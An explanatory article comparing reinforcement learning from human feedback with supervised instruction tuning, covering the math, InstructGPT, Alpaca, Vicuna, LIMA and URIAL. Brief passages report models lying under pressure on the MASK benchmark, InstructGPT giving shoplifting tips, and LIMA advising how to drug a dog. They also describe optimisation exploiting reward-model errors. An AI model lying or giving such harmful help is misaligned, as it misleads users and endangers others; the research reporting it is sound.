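# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus supervised instruction tuning in open model training

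## The two ways of training an assistant from a base model

Supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out written instructions. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. In RLHF, people compare answers and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce answers that such judges would favour. Preference-based tuning is the broader term for any training on comparisons, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning and whether people or other models judge the answers.

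OpenAI credited RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success. Developers of open models mostly began with SFT, because comparisons are expensive to collect and reinforcement learning takes more computing and engineering. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download; the developers of a fully open model also publish its data, its code and the weights saved at each stage of training. Lambert (2026), who helped develop the open Tülu 3 models, recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase in the months after ChatGPT. Preference data cost $100,000 to $1 million at the time, which open groups could not afford. Cheaper methods have since appeared, so the choice now depends less on money and more on how each kind of training affects the assistant.

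### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model continues text. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. When asked for the capital of France, a base model may not answer at all and may instead produce more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists on the web.

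The base model in these examples has the facts but not the habit of answering, because nothing in its training would have taught it to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Web text also contains much that people don't want an assistant to repeat. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception held by half the population, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

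### Imitating example answers

SFT keeps the objective of the base model and changes the text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on them, usually masking the prompt so that only the answer counts. For a prompt x and an example answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

loss = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

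Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the example more probable. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with behaviour cloning in robotics, where a machine copies an expert's recorded actions with no score for how they turn out.

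The simple supervised loss has drawbacks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate the weak examples in the data along with the strong ones.

The loss also carries no information about which other answers are bad. Probabilities sum to one, so making the example likelier must make something else less likely, but the loss does not depend on which answers those are. If the model gives the example answer a probability of 40% after training, the remaining 60% could be on sound paraphrases or on confident fabrications, and the loss on that example would be the same. Jiang and colleagues show this in another way, by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. In this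 form, the reward is larger when the model gave the example a lower probability. Only an answer that matches the example exactly gets any reward, so a correct answer in different words gets zero, the same as a dangerous one.

Another weakness of SFT appears only when the model is in use. During SFT, the model always continues from the example's own words, but once deployed, it continues from text it has written itself. An early mistake can therefore lead to a situation unlike anything in the examples, where further mistakes are more likely. In practice, SFT models still often generalise well beyond their examples, although there is no mathematical guarantee that they will.

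### Learning from comparisons

RLHF supplies the missing information by having judges look at answers the model might give. The standard procedure starts with an SFT model and has three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the assistant against the reward model.

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying the book, Lambert gives two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer describes how air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". Nobody had to write an ideal explanation to make this pair useful, and judging answers is often easier than writing them.

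Judges disagree, however. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own team picked the same summary only 73% of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict the probability of a preference, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

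P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that the judge picks A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

To build the reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Minimising it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

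Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation, but it can't represent differences between judges' preferences because it gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. If half the judges prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, the fitted scores for short and long answers will be nearly equal, just as they would be if no judge cared about length.

In the last part, the assistant generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The first RLHF systems for language models used an algorithm called PPO, which has to keep several large models in memory at once. What it maximises is not the reward alone:

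average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(p/p₀) over the assistant's own answers, where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the assistant in training and the SFT model it started from assign to an answer. The weight β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty to keep a tuned model close to natural language. Stiennon and colleagues use it to stop the assistant from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was fitted. The second purpose matters because a reward model is only an estimate. It can give high scores to nonsense that is far from its training data, and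 optimising against those scores will push the assistant towards producing it.

In a small example of how the two terms balance, a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50% under the SFT model. The better answer scores 1, the worse one scores 0, and β is 0.5. If training leaves the assistant unchanged, the objective is 0.5, which is the average reward with no penalty. If the assistant always gives the better answer, the objective is 0.65, which is a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35. The objective is highest, at 0.72, when the assistant gives the better answer about 88% of the time.

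The figure of 88% comes from a general formula. For any reward and any starting model, the optimum of the penalised objective is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the probability of each answer under the starting model, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and rescale. In the example the better answer gains a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, over the worse one, and 7.4/8.4 is 88%. With β at 1 the result would be 73%, the same as the judges' own rate of preference. With β at 0.1 the worse answer would all but vanish.

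The worse answer falls from 50% to 12% because the formula uses information about that answer, and the SFT loss has no counterpart to this. The result also depends on the starting model. If the better answer had begun at 1%, the same reward and β would lift it only to about 7%, and an answer that the SFT model would never give stays at zero. The formula describes the ideal optimum, which real training only approaches, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

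### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever is being trained to act, which here is the language model. Answers the model has just generated are called on-policy data, and answers from any other source, such as a human writer, another model or a much earlier version of the same model, are called off-policy data.

SFT on written examples is entirely off-policy. The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is on-policy, because the assistant writes the answers that the reward model scores. Preference pairs can be either, and pairs collected from the assistant become less representative of its current answers as training changes it. Ouyang and colleagues could in principle collect new comparisons from each new model, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models and only some from models already trained with PPO.

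The argument for on-policy data is that it exposes the mistakes this model makes. A pair in which both answers come from other models may teach the assistant to avoid an error it was never prone to. Lambert reports that in work around Tülu 3 in late 2024, preference data worked better when some of the answers came from the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, then had success with pairs that were entirely off-policy. They took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. The idea, known as delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a large enough difference in quality might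 make up for unfamiliar text, but they leave open how much on-policy data a recipe needs.

When the outside answers come from another model, training on them is a form of distillation. Most open recipes now rely on it somewhere.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Judging whether one training method is better than another requires a standard for what an assistant should be. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) proposed the most common one, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the shorter version that Ouyang and colleagues adopted, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. None of these qualities is directly observable, and every test of them captures only a part.

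Researchers usually test helpfulness by showing people two answers and counting how often they choose the new model's. Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena, did this on a large scale with anonymous pairs. But people's votes depend on much besides helpfulness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits were associated with winning votes on Chatbot Arena, and found stronger associations for structured formatting (a strength of 0.17) and verbosity (0.16) than for factual correctness (0.11). Admitting limitations or uncertainty had a slight negative association. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings, which rose 5.6 points for each standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a drop of 2.1 points.

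Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needed. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, notes that an earlier attempt to correct Arena's rankings for length and formatting changed the order of the models without settling whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Still, a method that trains on preferences and a test that counts them miss the same faults, which gives preference-based tuning a possibly undeserved advantage on this test. Ouyang and colleagues also note that their judges had not written the prompts and could only guess what the user wanted.

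People use "honesty" for at least three different things. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. A model that has learned a false date and repeats it is honest but not truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concludes from this distinction that even a system that knows little can always be honest, though it may not always be able to be truthful. Askell and colleagues also place calibration under honesty. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. But users see only the model's words, not its probabilities, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) stresses that a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still write every sentence in the same assured tone.

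Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to measure a model's honesty without being able to read its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a partial solution in *The MASK Benchmark*. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. Then they pressure the model, for example by requesting a press statement that would benefit from a false claim, and count a lie whenever its statement contradicts that belief.

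Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A truthfulness test alone would have made the larger models look more honest than they were. MASK covers only outright falsehoods, not misleading omissions. It also doesn't count evasive replies as lies, so a model that dodged every awkward question would get a perfect honesty score.

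Harmlessness is the hardest to measure, because harm depends on how people use the text. A common proxy is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for the model to continue. An automatic classifier then rates the toxicity of each continuation. Polite instructions for making a poison would pass this test, and so would a model that refused to say anything. Toxic text is also not always harmful. Ouyang and colleagues mention that it could be used to train a better toxicity filter. They at first asked their judges to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use them.

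The three properties can also conflict, most plainly when a user asks for something dangerous. Someone then has to decide which response counts as better, and that decision shapes the data. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told the judges in their final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) does not explicitly aim for honesty, on the view that techniques other than pure human feedback might serve it better, although its models did improve on honesty tests. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "RLHF" alone which of the three properties a model's trainers were aiming for.

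### What can differ between two recipes

In practice, RLHF nearly always follows SFT rather than replacing it. A base model that answers a question with more questions gives judges little worth comparing, and RLHF penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, so that starting point has to be sensible. Lambert writes that modern RLHF models always go through instruction tuning first. Outside preference training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check may start directly from a base model. For assistants, the comparison is usually between SFT alone and SFT followed by preference training.

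Comparisons between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seldom isolate the effect of the training method. Stiennon and colleagues reported that judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. But the SFT model had learned from summaries that Reddit users happened to write, whereas the RLHF model had gone through the same kind of SFT and was then trained using a large collection of judgements from labellers whom the researchers had trained to agree with them. The RLHF model therefore had better information about what the researchers wanted, as well as a different objective. It also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training.

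Training recipes can differ in their objective, their data, and the source of that data. The objective is the loss that training minimises, such as the SFT or DPO loss. In a fair test of the objective, two models would start from the same checkpoint and use the same set of preference pairs, but one would be trained to imitate the chosen answers and the other would be trained on the full pairs.

The data include the prompts, answers and judgements, and they vary in number, in the topics they cover and in what the judges were told to reward. A recipe whose preference pairs include many refusals of dangerous requests may produce a safer model than an SFT recipe with none, and the refusals would explain the difference. Lambert concludes that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

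The answers and judgements used in training can come from people or from other models. OpenAI paid contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. The instruction data for Tülu 3 are largely synthetic and draw on stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using answers from such a model can make the two methods harder to separate, because GPT-4o had itself been through preference training. An open model that only imitates GPT-4o's answers learns from text already shaped by other people's preferences, even though it has had no preference training of its own.

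## InstructGPT: a broad side-by-side comparison

Stiennon and colleagues had compared SFT with RLHF on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. With InstructGPT, OpenAI compared them on whatever its customers typed into a general-purpose model, and labellers clearly preferred the RLHF version. The company then made InstructGPT models the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first application of the company's alignment research to a product. Much of the expectation that RLHF beats SFT comes from this work, although the SFT model did as well or better on several tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

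### Labellers, prompts and models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Labellers agreed with each other on the better answer about 73% of the time.

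Labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The PPO step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers.

Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early SFT model on the labellers' answers, put it on a public test page, and collected the prompts customers typed there.

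Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 base models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and compared five versions:

- GPT-3 itself
- GPT-3 with a prefix that prompts it to follow instructions
- SFT
- PPO
- PPO-ptx, which mixes text from GPT-3's original training into the PPO step

"InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx. Its objective adds a third term to the one for ordinary RLHF:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀) + γ × average log p(pretraining text)

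The third term is the base model's own objective, so the assistant continues to train on next-token prediction while it learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters served all three model sizes, because this saved computing and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### Labellers' preferences

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71%, and to the 175B SFT model in 73%. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to these ratings.

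The best-known result is that labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. But GPT-3 is a base model, so this result shows the benefit of training a model to be an assistant, and SFT may account for much of that benefit. The 73% figure is the relevant one for comparing RLHF with SFT.

The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which could have favoured InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other labellers who had produced none of the data, and their preferences were similar. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the individual preferences of 40 people, although the new labellers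 came from the same two vendors.

The paper also compares models trained with the same supervised objective on different data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Against the SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts, the FLAN version won 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Changing the SFT data therefore mattered about as much to labellers as going from SFT to RLHF.

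### Invented facts and TruthfulQA

Some customer tasks are "closed-domain", meaning the answer should contain only information from the prompt, as in a summary. Labellers marked answers that added other information. According to figures OpenAI published with its announcement, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained invented facts, compared with 8% for the SFT models and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT. The rate with RLHF was therefore roughly half that of the base model, but more than twice that of SFT.

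Answer length may explain part of this. Most of the SFT data consisted of answers that labellers wrote to their own prompts, and these had a median length of 18 tokens. A model that imitates such short answers has few opportunities to add a false detail.

RLHF did better than SFT on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic judge rated 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model, 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx. These scores probably exaggerate the gap between SFT and PPO, because Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring overstated PPO's gains. Human judges found significant but small improvements over GPT-3, although the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

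The SFT model's answers were true 52% of the time, but nearly half of those true answers were uninformative. That share grew when the prompt included example questions and told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With evasive answers counted as truthful, the SFT model gave more true answers than PPO-ptx (85% against 61%), but fewer of its answers were both true and informative (21% against 32%). PPO scored highest on both measures, at 94% and 59%.

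### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without an instruction about tone. The table gives the average toxicity score of the 175B models' continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
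| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, RLHF brought no improvement over GPT-3, and SFT scored lowest. When the instruction asked for respectful text, SFT and PPO-ptx were about equal. When it asked for offensive text, the RLHF models produced far more of it than the others. RLHF had strengthened obedience to the instruction, whether it asked for respectful or offensive text.

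This fits the labelling rules, which put helpfulness first in the training data. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the 175B InstructGPT offered several methods. The results are therefore weak evidence of what RLHF could do for harmlessness if the labels rewarded refusals. SFT's low toxicity isn't a clear success either. Human raters also found its continuations the least toxic, but they liked them least and thought they fitted the prompts worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate.

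The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no preference scores 1 bit of entropy, and a model that always favours one sentence scores 0. On the gender pairs, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.74, SFT 0.50, PPO 0.62 and PPO-ptx 0.74. By this measure, SFT made the model more biased and InstructGPT left it unchanged. However, the score reflects only how strongly a model prefers one sentence, not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direction of the bias.

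### Losses on standard benchmarks

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some academic tasks, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table shows the 175B models' scores on four of the affected benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a paragraph) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
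| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Plain PPO lost the most, dropping 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. SFT also fell on three of the four tasks, so the losses were not specific to reinforcement learning. Other tasks improved, including RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, where accuracy rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 70% for SFT and 77% for PPO-ptx.

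Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the losses but roughly doubled PPO's training time. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3B model. Even at 100 times the usual weight, it lowered the reward without restoring performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. The penalty probably failed to restore performance because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills those prompts don't require.

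The size of the tax also depends on the reference model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in average benchmark score relative to that model. On translation, PPO-ptx lost 3 points relative to GPT-3 but gained almost 2 relative to the SFT model.

Some later studies found larger side effects from SFT than from reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused larger performance losses on tasks outside the training, across several datasets and model families. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that SFT on new tasks changed an assistant's safety and controllability more than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

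### Computing costs and other barriers

Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 175B SFT model took 4.9, the PPO-ptx model 60, and GPT-3's pretraining 3,640. RLHF used about 12 times as much compute as SFT but only 1.6% as much as pretraining, so compute was a minor obstacle for anyone who already had a model like GPT-3.

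Outsiders did not have such a model, since OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API. They also lacked the data. In the checklist attached to the published paper, Ouyang and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether they included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results, and whether they disclosed labellers' pay. Another group could have hired labellers, but would have struggled to collect tens of thousands of real users' prompts without an existing product.

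The engineering also took experience. Reward models overfitted if they were trained on the same comparisons more than once, and PPO runs without the pretraining mix broke down at learning rates slightly above the workable range. Researchers also kept revising the labelling instructions and answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room. The 60 petaflop/s-days cover one successful run and exclude the trials that led to it.

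### Differences besides the training objective

The 73% preference for InstructGPT over SFT comes from a comparison of two whole training recipes. The RLHF recipe included a similar SFT stage and then added human rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts, so it used much more human labour, and of a different kind.

The training prompts differed too. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the SFT data, while customers wrote 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for PPO. Since the test prompts also came from customers, the RLHF models had been trained on far more prompts like those on which labellers judged them. This could explain some of their advantage.

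The PPO models did not start from the SFT model that Ouyang and colleagues compared them with. That SFT model made 16 passes through the written answers, while the PPO models started from versions that had made two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. The researchers chose the SFT model's final checkpoint by reward model score, so it also benefited a little from the preference data.

A fair test of the training objective would include an SFT model trained on the answers that labellers ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues did not include one, though they mention imitating a subset of the comparison data as an idea for future work. Their result is good evidence that adding rankings and PPO to a modest set of written answers produces an assistant that people prefer, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the extra data.

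Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, controlled for the amount of data by giving every recipe the same total number of examples. They used DPO instead of PPO, on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, a mixture weighted towards preference pairs usually did best. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Dropping SFT entirely hurt performance, especially in mathematics, where the base model often gave an answer without any reasoning. Using just under a tenth of the examples for SFT first largely fixed this.

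## Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA: open models trained on demonstrations alone

OpenAI's results made RLHF attractive, but nobody outside the company had its base model, its customers' prompts or its labellers' rankings. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. By mid-March, the programmer Simon Willison noted, people had the smallest model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi and a mobile phone. Open developers now had a capable base model, and example answers (demonstrations) were the cheapest training data for it because OpenAI's assistants could write them.

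### Alpaca and Vicuna

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) started *Alpaca* with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT, and had it generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning the 7B LLaMA on the generated examples took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $100.

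Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. It invented facts more often than text-davinci-003, and gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. The team later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

Vicuna followed within weeks. A group from several universities trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The answers were longer than Alpaca's, many conversations had several turns, and the data cost nothing to generate. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $140 for the 7B model and $300 for the 13B one.

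LMSYS claimed in its announcement that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This figure came from GPT-4, which compared the two models' answers to 80 questions and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna got 638 points in total and ChatGPT got 693. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific", and found GPT-4 a poor judge of coding and mathematics. Vicuna's score also depended on which model it was compared with, since it got 704 points when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca.

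Preference data cost hundreds of times as much as either project, and staffing was another obstacle. In *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, Lambert (2024) estimated that doing RLHF well still took a team of five or more with a strong engineering focus. Lambert also observed that instruction tuning had attracted many individuals and small labs, while only a few organisations led on preference training.

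However, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had both been trained with RLHF, so the success of Alpaca and Vicuna provides little evidence of what SFT could do when neither the model nor the source of its demonstrations has had preference training.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA (short for "less is more for alignment") is a better test of that, because people wrote its data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection. The prompts varied widely, but the answers had a consistent style. For example, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and dropped any written in the first person.

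The LIMA experiment was meant to test the paper's "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format, of the many it has seen, to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model.

Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers to 300 prompts at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, Anthropic's Claude in 46% and GPT-4 in 43%. LIMA also did better than a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. In a separate check of 50 answers, the researchers rated half as excellent and 12% as failures.

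The result against text-davinci-003 attracted attention because that model had gone through RLHF. But the two models also had different base models and different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The result shows that a model can give answers people like without preference training. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether such training would have improved LIMA. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Different people wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact and, as the paper acknowledges, shared some assumptions.

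Smaller experiments on the 7B LLaMA tested what makes a good set of examples. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles. Making the training set up to 16 times larger brought no improvement. Adding only 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

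LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data had 13 examples of how to decline a harmful request, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to "slip something into" the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

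Zhou and colleagues also found that the usual measure of SFT progress, how well the model predicts held-out answers, got worse during training even as LIMA's own answers improved. They therefore chose the final checkpoint by reading answers to 50 prompts. This introduced a little human preference, much as OpenAI had done when it chose its SFT checkpoint by reward model score.

### Prompting instead of training

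If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first examined how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose.

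The base model ranked the token chosen by the tuned model first 78% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens were strongly shifted, meaning they fell outside the base model's top three. One of the tuned models was trained with RLHF and the other two with SFT alone. Many of the strongly shifted tokens were words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", and the base and tuned models differed most near the start of an answer.

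These figures support the hypothesis less strongly than they seem to. The base model always continued from text the chat model had written, so it never had to start a good answer itself. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 200-token answer, 6% is 12 tokens, and if one of them is "cannot" where the base model would have put "Here", the answer becomes a refusal.

Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids these problems because the base model wrote the whole answer. Their method, URIAL, put a general description of an assistant and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, before each question and left the weights unchanged. The examples began by engaging with the question, listed points in detail and ended with a summary. One of them responded to a request for ways to torture a friend. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, factuality and three other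 qualities, and ChatGPT scored their safety. All the models in the table are based on Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Vicuna 7B (SFT) | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (SFT and RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

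Three examples in the prompt closed most of the gap between the base model and the tuned ones. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official SFT version, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for Llama 2 70B Chat.

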